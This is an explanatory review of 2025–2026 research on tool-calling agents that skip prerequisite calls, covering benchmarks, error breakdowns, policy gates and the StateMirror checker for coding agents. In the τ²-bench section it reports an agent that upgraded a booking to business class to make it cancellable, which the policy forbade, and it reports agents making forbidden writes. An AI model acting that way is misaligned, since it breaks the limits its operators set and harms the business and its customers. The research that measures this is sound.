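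FuncBenchGen generates each task from scratch, so no model can have been trained on it. It first creates a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one function to another means that the second takes the first one's output as an input. It then gives each function a random name and a tool schema, and asks the model for the value of one variable without showing it the graph. The prompt supplies the starting values, such as 731 for `mfmjsy`.

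The model has to reconstruct the graph by matching types. In one example, `func_yep` produces a value of "type_beo with subtype_dej". The input `riivq` of `func_ayj` has the same type and subtype, so the output of `func_yep` belongs there. When Maekawa and colleagues linked functions by identical variable names instead, the tasks became too easy.

Every value is a random three-digit integer. A function returns the correct output only if it receives the correct inputs. Otherwise it returns a random number, with no error message.

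The program controls how many functions a task needs, how deep the graph is (the length of its longest chain of dependencies) and how many distractors there are, which are functions the task doesn't need. A connected distractor accepts the output of a needed function, but its own output doesn't help complete the task. A disconnected distractor has types that match none of the needed functions. In the main test, each of seven models was given 1,150 tasks that needed 5, 10 or 20 functions. A model could make several calls per turn, up to a total of twice as many as the task required.

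### Size, depth and distractors

GPT-5 solved 72.5 per cent of the tasks that needed five functions, 38.2 per cent of those that needed ten and 15.0 per cent of those that needed 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the five-function tasks with 46.5 per cent, but solved only 6.0 per cent of the 20-function tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 12.0 per cent of the five-function tasks and almost none of those that needed more. All seven models tested date from 2025, so these rates don't describe the best current models.

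Depth matters as much as size. On tasks with ten functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90 per cent at depth 1, where nine functions feed the target directly, but less than 30 per cent at depths of 4 to 8. It did slightly better at depths of 8 and 9 than at 5 to 7, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. At depth 9, the ten functions form a single chain, so the model has no branches to track. These models therefore did worst on graphs that combined long chains with branches.

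Connected distractors lowered success the most. GPT-5 solved 80 per cent of the five-function tasks that had no distractors. If the baseline that Maekawa and colleagues report for a later test reuses the same runs, it implies a rate of about 57 per cent when all the distractors were connected. Disconnected distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success, but GPT-5 did better with them than with no distractors. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the extra functions may prompt GPT-5 to consider its calls more carefully. The comparison rests on few tasks, since only 115 of the 1,150 had no distractors.

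Those 115 tasks are still informative because every function on the list was needed, so the model couldn't choose an irrelevant one. GPT-5 failed 4 of the 20 tasks with five functions and 32 of the 45 with ten. Its failed runs averaged 5.0 and 9.6 calls, or about one per function, so it was probably calling the right functions but in the wrong order or with the wrong values.

### What was wrong with the faulty calls

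The software checks each call for four errors in order and labels a faulty call with the first one it finds: "unlisted function", "wrong number of inputs", "value not yet known" (a dependency violation) or "incorrect value" (a wrong-value error).

| Model | Faulty calls | Value not yet known | Incorrect value | Unlisted function | Wrong number of inputs | Violations as a share of all calls (estimate) |
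|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6,054 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 13,180 | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,756 | 69.1% | 28.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 235 | 81.3% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9,472 | 74.0% | 25.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3,597 | 73.2% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 8,560 | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39% |

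The estimates in the last column combine the published error totals with the average number of calls per run, and assume that each faulty call counts once.

Dependency violations made up at least two-thirds of the faulty calls for every model. The seven models together produced about 33,000 dependency violations and roughly 160 schema errors.

The shortage of schema errors may be weak evidence about the models, though, because the example tool definition in the paper sets `strict` to true. Where a provider honours that setting, a model that starts a call too early can't leave the field out, so the call fails the third check instead of the second.

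The percentages can also mislead without the totals. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share of violations but by far the fewest, about 190, because it usually stopped after about one call in the runs it failed.

### Two failures by GPT-5

Maekawa and colleagues trace two of GPT-5's failed runs in detail. Both tasks needed ten functions, had a depth of five and included ten connected distractors.

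In one run, GPT-5 successfully called `func_hoj` fifth. Its seventh and eighth calls were to two distractors, `func_pbb` and `func_ped`. Its ninth was to `func_nss`, which the task required. It passed the correct values from two earlier functions but used the output of `func_pbb` where the output of `func_hoj` belonged. The correct value was already in the trajectory, so this is a wrong-value error.

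In the other run, GPT-5 never called `func_rgy` or `func_sqo`, which the task required. Its fifth and ninth calls were to the target function, `func_xrx`, and used values from `func_qcu` and `func_otq` that didn't belong there. Both were dependency violations because the run had not yet produced the values `func_xrx` needed.

The same mistake could explain both runs. In each, GPT-5 passed a value to an input of a different type. It might have done so because it misread the graph, even if it correctly tracked which functions had run. The error would then count as a dependency violation if the correct value did not yet exist, and as a wrong-value error if it did.

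### What the counts can hide

The third check tests only whether the needed value exists, so a call could be labelled "value not yet known" whether the model copied the wrong output, invented a number or put two dependent calls in one turn. Because of the order of the checks, a call with one missing value and one incorrect value counts only as a violation, so the table undercounts wrong values.

One early violation can produce several wrong-value errors further along the chain. After a violation, the function returns a random number, and the software treats the output variable as established but wrong. If the model then passes that number to the correct next function, the new call fails the fourth check. The model can also repeat a misreading of the graph, as in the two calls to `func_xrx`. The table counts calls, so it doesn't show how many tasks contained a violation or which fault came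 first.

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate new mistakes from those caused by earlier ones. In their tasks, the model must copy a number into the next tool and choose that tool by whether the number is odd or even. At a depth of six, Llama-3.1-8B made the right call 57 per cent of the time when it continued from a correct history, but only 18 per cent when it continued from its own history. By that measure, its earlier mistakes reduced its accuracy by about 69 per cent.

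Most of that loss came from the scoring. Once a model had made a mistake, it could not learn the numbers on the reference path, so the scorer marked all 869 later calls as wrong. When Noorain and colleagues instead checked whether each call continued correctly from the number the model had, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by about 15 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 per cent for ALLaM-2-7B. In FuncBenchGen, a model can recover from a mistake by repeating the call with the right inputs, but the benchmark's error totals probably also exceed the number of separate mistakes.

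### A retail benchmark with searchable tools

The tools in PlanBench-XL, which Liu, Lin and colleagues published in June 2026, have meaningful names. The agent searches for tools by the data it has, the data it wants or both. In each of its 100 turns, it can search, make one call or give its final answer.

The environment applies the subset rule to 56 types of retail data. It also marks a final answer as wrong if the agent has not reached the requested type, even when the value is right.

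The prompt explains how orders, payments, deliveries and returns normally follow one another, but the route through the tools can be quite different, so general knowledge of how shops work is not enough to find it. In one task, the agent knows a delivery attempt and needs the number of the account that paid. A valid route runs from the delivery attempt to the shipment and the order, then through the return request, its review and the refund to the payment authorization, the payment attempt and the account. In a related task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched for a tool that would lead directly from an order to its payment method, but none existed.

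Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 per cent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1 per cent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2 per cent, GPT-5.4 51.9 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 19.0 per cent. The other five models (GPT-5.4 Mini, three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B) each solved at most 3.1 per cent.

The rate of invalid calls predicts these results only loosely, with a correlation of −0.44 across the ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher rate of invalid calls than GPT-5.4 but solved more tasks. Fewer than 4 per cent of Qwen3-14B's calls were invalid, yet it solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks.

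Many failures involved no violation. Liu, Lin and colleagues examined the valid calls in failed runs by four of the models, and classed a call as progress if it produced a new value on some correct route. In 72.4 per cent of its failures, GPT-5.4 made some progress, then called a tool that didn't lead to the goal and never made progress again. Such a call satisfies the subset rule because the agent has the inputs for it.

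In 78.0 per cent of these unproductive calls in failed runs, the model had already found a tool that would have moved it forward. About three-quarters of the unproductive calls used tools from recent searches, while 44.7 per cent of the cases with a useful alternative involved one from more than two searches earlier. Models may forget what they found, but they also didn't reliably choose the useful tool when it appeared again in recent results after they had gone astray, which happened in 42.5 per cent of cases.

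This analysis includes dependency violations only under "format errors", a category the paper doesn't break down. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B makes the same mistake with a default payment method that GPT-5.4 made in the run described earlier.

PlanBench-XL also includes a harder version in which the environment replaced some useful tools with faulty ones. When a faulty tool returned a wrong value without an error, the agents used that value in a later call 42.2 per cent of the time, but no agent passed on an explicit error message. FuncBenchGen's random outputs also come without an error, so agents that behaved the same way there would use them in later calls.

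### Other benchmarks from 2026

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records only the first invalid call in each run, which avoids counting knock-on errors. It covers 564 tasks from three existing benchmarks and assigns each first failure to one of five causes: a schema failure, a dependency failure (a missing, outdated or wrongly typed value), an unmet precondition, a change that the environment rejects, or information that the agent hasn't gathered. A call with both a schema failure and a dependency failure is counted as a schema failure. The paper doesn't report how many failures fell into each category, so it can't be used to confirm FuncBenchGen's proportions.

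With a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, GPT-5.4 made at least one invalid call in 61 of 200 runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. GPT-4.1 did so in 76 runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 126. On 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, the counts for the three models were 9, 26 and 79, in the same order.

Many runs recover, so a benchmark that scores only the outcome can miss the failure. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote a plan first and then followed it, 190 of its 200 leaderboard runs contained an invalid call, yet 138 of those runs succeeded. Rezaeian and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to delete a contact. It passes the phone number as the contact's stored ID, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then searches by phone number, receives the real ID and deletes the contact. The first call is a dependency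 violation, though it fits the schema because the phone number and the ID are both strings. The final state is still exactly what the user wanted.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) reports results that seem to contradict FuncBenchGen. Its models made substantially fewer errors in values passed between calls than in values taken from the user's request. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. FuncBenchGen gives each starting value next to the exact name of its variable, which leaves the model almost nothing to interpret, whereas a real user says "the Miramar, the weekend after next". The most common failure in the orchestration study was also to stop early after a parameter error, which left fewer chances to make a mistake between calls.

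### Inferring the order and keeping track of it

To avoid a violation in FuncBenchGen, a model must infer the dependency graph and track its position in it. Maekawa and colleagues emphasize tracking, writing that models struggle to follow which variables earlier calls have established. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) emphasizes inference, arguing that failure in tasks with hidden dependencies often comes from constructing the wrong graph.

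GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both FuncBenchGen and CostBench. On CostBench, GPT-5 made one dependency violation and Gemini 2.5 Pro made none. On FuncBenchGen, violations made up roughly 26 per cent of GPT-5's calls and 21 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Both models can evidently keep track of a short, known sequence, so their violations on FuncBenchGen must come from something that CostBench lacks.

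The hidden graph is the obvious possible explanation for the difference in results, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too. CostBench tasks take two to five successful calls, its tools have descriptive names, and its environment explicitly rejects calls made too early. FuncBenchGen tasks can need 20 calls, and the model gets no indication that it has made a mistake.

The trial with identical variable names is a closer comparison, because it made the graph easier to see without reducing the number of steps or values. But Maekawa and colleagues report only that the tasks became too easy, without figures, and matching names would also make it easier to put each value in the right place. Similarly, both Llama models that Noorain and colleagues tried made no mistakes on a control version of their odd-or-even tasks that gave the order of the tools.

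Stating the order doesn't help every model as much. About a fifth of GPT-4o's calls on CostBench were still violations. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a related gap in ten combinations of models and harnesses. The agents judged well whether a proposed action was justified, but when they ran the task themselves, they often acted before they had finished investigating. In workflows with several actions, they also left prerequisites unresolved.

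The reminder test in FuncBenchGen, covered in a later section, provides evidence about tracking because it repeats the known values without revealing the graph. The opposite experiment would print the graph in the prompt and change nothing else. Any violations that disappeared would have come from errors in inferring the order, and those that remained would suggest errors in tracking or a failure to wait for results. Maekawa and colleagues don't report such a test.

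## Prerequisites set by a user or a written policy

CostBench and PlanBench-XL reject a call whose inputs the agent hasn't obtained. Business software is often less strict. An airline may require its staff to look up a reservation before cancelling it. But the cancellation tool needs only a reservation number, which the customer can give in the first message, so the call runs even if nobody has looked up the reservation.

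In service work, many prerequisites come from a company's written policy. The agent may have to check a record, confirm the customer's identity or get consent before it acts. These prerequisites often aren't arguments of the call. For example, if the policy allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, the agent needs the booking date to decide whether to cancel, but the cancellation call doesn't include that date. The subset rule can still cover this case if a developer adds the booking date to the tool's required inputs, I(T).

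### A simulated service desk

Much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated service desks. The agent works for an airline, a shop or a phone company. It receives a policy document, read tools that look things up, and write tools that change the database. Another language model plays the customer. The airline domain has 50 tasks, six read tools, six write tools and a database of 2,000 reservations.

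For the airline and the shop, the score depends mainly on whether the database ends in the expected state. An agent that skips a required lookup therefore scores the same as one that performs it, if both make the same changes.

*Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing such policies, describes an airline run in which GPT-5.4 Mini cancelled two reservations and got full credit. The model never made the required check that the customer hadn't already flown. It also upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, which the policy doesn't permit. Only the missing check is a dependency violation, since the upgrade broke a rule without skipping an earlier step. Over the 50 airline tasks, the unguarded agent broke *Soteria*'s rules 29 times.

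### Turning manuals into tests

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores the procedure a model follows. Software samples passages from a manual, and GPT-5.4 writes a realistic request that involves them. GPT-5.4 then translates the passages into rules twice, independently.

One translation is a list of checks on the agent's calls. If an employee requests a monitor that is in stock, the checks might require a call to `check_inventory`, require it to come before the call that assigns a warehouse picker, and forbid calls to `create_purchase_order`. The other translation gives each tool preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS does.

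Either translation could be wrong, so a program called Z3 searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which they disagree. In an early version of the monitor task, the checks required both the inventory check and the picker assignment, but in either order. Z3 found a sequence that assigned the picker first, which passed the checks but broke a precondition in the other translation. The software then added the missing ordering rule. Anand and colleagues discarded tasks that still had conflicts after five rounds of repair and inspected the rest by hand. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 remained. They cover the three τ²-bench domains, company purchasing and travel, airline cabin safety, and a doctor's job in a video game.

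Six models attempted each task five times. The table divides the 10,895 failed checks by cause.

| What went wrong | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call with the required arguments | 6,349 | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that a rule about order uses as its reference point (a "missing anchor") | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
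| The agent made both calls, but in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent satisfied none of several permitted alternatives | 105 | 1% |

Missing calls (the first two rows) make up 76 per cent of the failures, by the paper's rounding. The tools that agents skipped most often were mostly lookups, and the one they skipped most was the lookup for item details in the shop. Anand and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mainly measures whether agents make the right calls at all, rather than whether they make them in the right order.

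### One skipped lookup, several labels

The 2 per cent figure covers only cases in which the agent made both calls, so it does not contradict FuncBenchGen, where dependency violations made up at least two-thirds of the faulty calls. An agent that has already changed an order has little reason to look up the items afterwards. If it never does, the lookup counts as missing rather than late, although in both cases the agent changed the order without first looking up the items.

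Suppose that an agent changes the items in an order without looking them up. The label depends on how the test states the rule.

| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent must look up the items | Missing required call |
| A change to the order must come after an item lookup | Missing anchor, or wrong order if the agent looks up the items later |
| The agent must not change this order | Forbidden call |

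One run can also fail several checks. In one shop task, the customer wants to swap an item in an order that can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6-36B made six lookups and did not change the order in any of its five attempts. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 8B each looked up the order and immediately changed it in all five attempts. Those runs failed the checks for the item lookups they skipped and the check that forbade the change.

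A missing call is a dependency violation only if the agent later made a call that needed it. Required calls are also missing when an agent gives up early. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no calls in 21 per cent of its failures on the cabin-safety tasks. Similarly, only some forbidden calls were dependency violations, such as purchase orders placed without the required stock check. The most common forbidden call in the τ²-bench tasks was transferring the customer to a human when the agent should have handled the request. The breakdown therefore doesn't give a rate of dependency violations.

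Anand and colleagues also report how often an agent used a write tool before any read tool. On the airline tasks, Qwen3.6-36B never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 4.5 per cent of attempts, Gemma 4 8B in 15.5 per cent, and Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in about 30 per cent. They credit Qwen3.6-36B's lead on the airline and shop tasks to reading first. Reading first can't be enough, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 8B also never wrote first on the shop tasks, yet passed fewer than 30 per cent of attempts. The measure is also lenient, since it doesn't count the bad item swap above, where the agent had read the order but not the items.

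### Writes that the tool accepts

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied what happens when a tool doesn't enforce the policy. Their main agent, gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, worked on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. In 78 per cent of the observed failures, the database ended in the wrong state and no tool had returned an error.

They then added four checks, which they call gates. Each gate is a short program that runs before a write, reads the database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. Only one gate checks specifically for a dependency violation.

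| Gate | What it blocks | Is the blocked call a dependency violation? |
|---|---|---|
| `must_read_before_write` | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | Yes |
| `cancellation_eligibility` | Cancelling a reservation when the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flown segments forbid it | Only if the agent also skipped the lookup |
| `baggage_allowance` | Charging the wrong price for bags, or removing bags against the policy | Not in itself; a wrong price is a wrong-value error if the agent had the facts |
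| `passenger_count` | Changing the number of passengers | No, because the policy never allows it |

An agent can read an entire reservation, and so have all the information it needs, but still cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel.

The gates raised success from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, with 250 runs per condition. A repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. Success rose slightly when Reddy and colleagues removed `must_read_before_write` from a larger set of five gates. The experiment shows that software can stop many silent policy violations, but it provides little evidence that dependency violations caused the failures.

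Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked write with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a block as false if the reference solution makes the same write. By that standard, 20 of the 90 blocks by `must_read_before_write` were false. But if the gate worked as described, the agent hadn't read the record in those 20 cases either, so they were still dependency violations even though the writes were correct.

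The baggage gate was inaccurate, since 40 of its 42 blocks stopped writes that the reference solution makes. More accurate rules are possible in this domain. A larger set in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) blocked none of the 49 writes in the reference solutions.

The benefit also depends on the tools. The shop's tools already enforce many of their own conditions, and with similar gates added, successes fell from 40 to 37 in 64 runs, a difference that chance could explain. With the stronger gpt-5.2 on the airline tasks, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. Reddy and colleagues call that result suggestive because they didn't repeat it. The gates did block at least one write in 43 of the model's 250 runs, so the stronger model also attempted writes that the rules forbid.

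### Right answers without the lookup

Comparing the final database with the expected one reveals a wrong cancellation, but not a correct one that the agent made without first checking whether it was allowed. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM (2026) counted such cases in *Near-Miss*. For each database write, their software runs a program generated from the policy and records which lookups that program needs. It then searches the trajectory for those lookups or others that return the same information. If it finds none and the database still ends in the right state, the run is a near-miss.

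They tested six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Near-misses made up between 8 per cent (Qwen2.5-72B) and 17 per cent (GPT-5 Chat) of the runs that included a write. The denominator includes runs that ended in the wrong state, so the share among successful runs with a write must be higher. The check that agents skipped most often was confirming a flight's status before moving a customer onto it.

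Many near-misses depend on the customer telling the truth. If a customer says they booked this morning, an agent may cancel the booking without checking its date. In another example, a patient booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price, and almost all agents skip the membership lookup. When a policy requires the agent to verify a claim, only the company's records can meet the prerequisite.

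In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues ran, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled the request correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16.

Neither study measured missing consent, although service policies often require explicit confirmation before a change. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, show that a very short rule can deny a protected call if there is no record of approval. Judging whether the user agreed is still difficult. Kong and colleagues gave that job to a language model in their distillation study on τ²-bench (see the section on training).

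### Which Alex?

An agent also needs to know which person or record the user means. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, propose that a call should run only after every required target has a concrete identifier. To "email Alex about the launch", the agent would need the ID of one specific contact. Because the agent could get an ID by guessing, they also require the best match to score above a threshold and beat the second-best by a set margin. Otherwise, the agent asks the user or delays the call.

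The test had 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Each took a single step, and the prompt included the available records, so the agent didn't have to look anything up. The test ran five models with six methods. Four methods told the model to choose a call. The other two let it ask or defer, and applied the rule through instructions in the prompt rather than a separate scoring program.

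Every method chose the right tool every time. The four that had to act chose the wrong target in 24 to 26 per cent of runs and completed 74 to 75 per cent of the tasks. The two that could ask never chose the wrong target, but they completed only 26.0 and 31.7 per cent of the tasks.

Going by the published percentages, the simplest method acted on the wrong target 78 times in 300 runs. Of these, 25 came from tasks that had no single correct target, such as a request to delete "the old launch plan" when there were several. Only the user could supply the missing identifier, so acting without it was a dependency violation. The other 53 were wrong-value errors, in which the available information identified the target but the model chose a different one. Forty of them involved calendar events that the model had to tell apart by details such as date or purpose.

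This method required the model to choose a target, so the 25 violations don't measure how often a model would guess if it were free to ask. The better of the two cautious methods held off in 205 of its 300 runs, but only 25 of those needed an answer from the user. It avoided all 78 wrong actions, but completed 127 fewer tasks correctly. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but that measure covers only tasks with a single plausible target.

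### What an error log leaves out

These studies use tool errors, the final database state and the trajectory as evidence. The table shows what each reveals when an agent skips a required lookup and then writes to the database.

| What happens to the write | Does the tool return an error? | Does this write leave a wrong state? | Does the trajectory show the missing lookup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects it | Yes | No | Yes |
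| The policy forbids it, but the tool accepts it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The policy would have allowed it after the lookup | No | No | Yes |

The second and third rows show silent violations, which don't appear in an error log, so the log undercounts dependency violations when tools are permissive. The violation in the third row can also occur with strict tools. A shop's cancellation tool may check that an order is still pending, but not whether the agent had this information before making the call.

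Error rates from different systems are therefore hard to compare. The same agent, acting with the same care, could cause many errors in a shop with strict tools and few at an airline with permissive ones. Adding a check to a tool can also increase the number of logged errors while reducing the number of wrong changes.

Searching trajectories avoids this problem, but the search has to recognise every valid way of getting the information. Rabinovich and colleagues labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7 per cent. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly those cases. Code written by GPT-5.1 Codex reported 17 per cent for one agent and 20 per cent for the other, because it often missed lookups that the agents had made.

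## Logs of coding agents and reports from developers

A coding agent that acts too early, for example by running a script that doesn't exist yet, often gets an error message. Its logs therefore show more of these mistakes than a customer-service agent's would, since a customer-service tool may accept a call that skipped a required lookup. Shan and colleagues counted such errors in 4,398 runs by coding agents before they built StateMirror, the checker described in the first section.

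### How the researchers chose and labelled the calls

The runs used SWE-agent, a harness that gives a model commands for searching, editing and running code. In each run, the model tried to resolve an issue, such as a bug report on GitHub, and succeeded if the project's tests passed afterwards.

Shan and colleagues started with a public set of 80,036 runs and kept at most one failed and one resolved run for each issue, which left 3,560 failed and 838 resolved runs with 120,801 calls between them. They then used software to search for calls that had produced an error, either when a command ran or because SWE-agent's editor rejected the call. Two of the researchers separately examined each candidate, using the run's history and the state of the files just before the call, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 calls assumed something false about the environment.

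The two annotators put 95.6 per cent of these calls in the same category. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, was 0.869, where 1 is perfect. Both figures cover only the confirmed calls, so they measure agreement on the type of false assumption, not on whether a candidate contained one.

The runs date from 2024. Nebius generated them as training data with various open-weight models, according to its paper *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. Later batches came mostly from versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B that Nebius had trained on earlier batches. Only about one run in six resolved its issue. These models are far behind current ones, and Shan and colleagues don't break their results down by model.

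### How often the errors occurred

At least one such call appeared in 46.6 per cent of failed runs and 32.3 per cent of resolved runs. Among the affected runs, failed runs averaged 5.3 such calls and resolved runs 3.1. The difference also holds among issues that have both a failed and a resolved run, so issue difficulty can't fully explain it. Run length probably explains part of it, since failed runs averaged 30 calls and resolved runs 16. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2 per cent in failed runs and 6.2 per cent in resolved runs.

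The table gives the categories from the study and adds, in the last column, how each relates to dependency violations.

| What the call got wrong | Calls | Share | Runs affected | Is it a dependency violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A path passed to the editor | 3,469 | 36.2% | 946 | If an earlier step should have created the file |
| A module or package to import | 2,346 | 24.5% | 689 | If an earlier step should have written or installed it |
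| A name or function in the code | 1,677 | 17.5% | 471 | If an earlier step should have defined it |
| The tool schema | 1,220 | 12.7% | 101 | No, these are schema errors |
| A path or working directory in a command | 688 | 7.2% | 249 | If an earlier step should have created it |
| The editor's state | 191 | 2.0% | 131 | If no file was open |
| A software version | 4 | 0.04% | 1 | If an earlier step should have installed it |

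The two kinds of path error make up 43.3 per cent of the total, and the two kinds of error about Python code and packages make up 41.9 per cent.

Schema errors are much more common here than in FuncBenchGen, where seven models made only about 160. But they come from just 101 runs, which averaged 12 errors each because they kept repeating a mistake. For example, one agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200. The tool accepts only a search term and a filename, so it looked for a file called "100".

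### Missing, or not created yet

The categories don't separate files that were never part of the project from files the agent hadn't created yet, and only the second case is a dependency violation.

Both cases occurred in a later run on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. At step 7, the agent tried to run a script that imported `repro_app`, which didn't exist yet. After a warning from StateMirror, the agent created the missing definitions. At step 17, it tried to run tests from `django/db/models/fields/tests.py`. That file didn't exist either, but the agent had the wrong path, so the call would have failed at any point in the run. The agent then switched to the project's real test program, `tests/runtests.py`.

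A researcher could separate many of these cases by checking what the agent did next. If it created the missing file, the call was probably too early, and if it changed the path, the original path was probably wrong. The trajectories contain this information, but Shan and colleagues don't report how many cases were of each kind.

The clearest dependency violations are in the small category of errors involving the editor's state. SWE-agent's editor changes whichever file is open, so the agent has to open a file before it can edit. Even this category includes a different kind of error, in which the agent gives line numbers outside the file.

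Without the schema errors, 8,375 calls remain, or 6.9 per cent of all calls. That is a rough upper limit on dependency violations that caused a visible error, and the true figure may be far lower. The count excludes silent violations because the search started from errors.

Developers also report cases where the missing step is obvious. In *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, Dolezal (2026) describes an agent whose tests failed because they couldn't import a package. The package's source code was there, but nobody had built it into the compiled files that the tests needed. Agents learned that the package had to be built first in 59 of 107 sessions on the same project, though the post doesn't show that all 59 began with a failed test. Dolezal writes for Dosu, which sells shared memory for agents.

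When an agent runs the tests before the build in a project it has never seen, it doesn't yet know that a build is necessary. Running the tests may be a sensible way to find out, because the error does little harm and shows which package is missing. A count of failed calls includes these attempts along with real lapses, in which the agent loses track of a step it knew was required.

### The cost of recovering

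Shan and colleagues also tracked what happened after 1,606 of the failed commands. They left out editor rejections because agents rarely repeat the same editor command. They counted an agent as recovered once it successfully ran its intended command with the right file, module or name.

Agents recovered in 1,120 cases, taking a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. Many of those tokens probably come from the conversation itself, which the model rereads at each step.

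In the other 30.3 per cent of cases, the agent never retried the command and continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task. The abandoned command may not have caused the failure, since 81 per cent of the sampled runs failed. Giving up on a command can be the right decision, for example when the agent learns that a module doesn't exist and needs a different approach.

### Checking the files before the call runs

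StateMirror checks different conditions for different operations. Reading a file, for example, requires the file to exist, while creating one requires only that the folder exist. If the program can't determine whether a condition holds, it allows the call.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on 2,508 calls from failed runs by four coding agents. Human annotators had found a false assumption in 1,401 of them. The study compared the method with others, including three language models acting as judges and a linter, which checks code for mistakes without running it. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged calls that were faulty, with recall, the share of faulty calls that were flagged.

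| Method | Faulty calls caught (of 1,401) | Valid calls flagged (of 1,107) | F1 | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1,011 | 64 | 0.817 | 1.5 ms |
| Flag any call with a recognisable condition, without checking it | 1,371 | 995 | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 749 | 330 | 0.604 | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 759 | 427 | 0.587 | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 624 | 185 | 0.565 | 16.8 s |
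| Linter | 35 | 131 | 0.045 | 0.004 ms |

StateMirror's precision was 0.940 and its recall 0.722. The linter caught almost nothing because it didn't compare the code's imports with the files in the project. The judges received a description of the project but couldn't look at its files, so the test doesn't show how well a model would do with access to them.

More than half the calls in the test were faulty, so flagging every call would have given an F1 score of 0.717, higher than any judge's score. Precision is more useful here, because a checker that often blocks valid calls would slow down every run.

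Most of StateMirror's false alarms involved files that an earlier step or the call itself had generated, text that only looked like a path, or temporary conditions that the researchers couldn't reconstruct. The generated files existed, or would have by the time the call needed them, but they were missing from the checker's copy of the project.

The checker remained precise in live use. Shan and colleagues ran SWE-agent on 385 tasks with the checker set only to log warnings. The checker flagged 50 calls, 46 of which failed immediately. When they reran the affected tasks and blocked the faulty calls, the agent's first replacement call worked in 45 of 46 cases.

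A second test measured how blocking a faulty call affected the rest of the run. StateMirror found a false assumption in 79 of 475 runs with Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open-weight model. The researchers replayed each of the 79 up to the faulty call, blocked it, and let the agent continue. Blocking cut the average time by 15.8 per cent, from 739 to 623 seconds, and token use by 11.8 per cent. The average number of steps fell from 56.0 to 52.7.

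The agent resolved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking, which suggests that the errors mainly slowed the agent down, at least for this model. But a warning gives the agent much the same information as the error message would have, only sooner, so the test can't show how the agent would have done if it had never made the mistake.

The 79 affected runs are 17 per cent of the total, compared with 43.9 per cent of the runs from 2024. Part of the gap comes from the method, since StateMirror misses some errors that human annotators would find. Among the resolved runs from 2024 that had errors, it found at least one error in 81.5 per cent. If it missed a similar share here, the true proportion of affected runs would be about 20 per cent. The newer model probably makes fewer of these mistakes, but the tasks were also different.

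### Advice on dependent calls in one turn

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude puts dependent calls in separate turns but "might occasionally batch calls" that depend on each other, such as creating a resource and then updating it. The documentation doesn't give a rate for this. Anthropic tells developers they don't need to detect these batches in advance, because Claude should recognise the dependency from the error and repeat the call.

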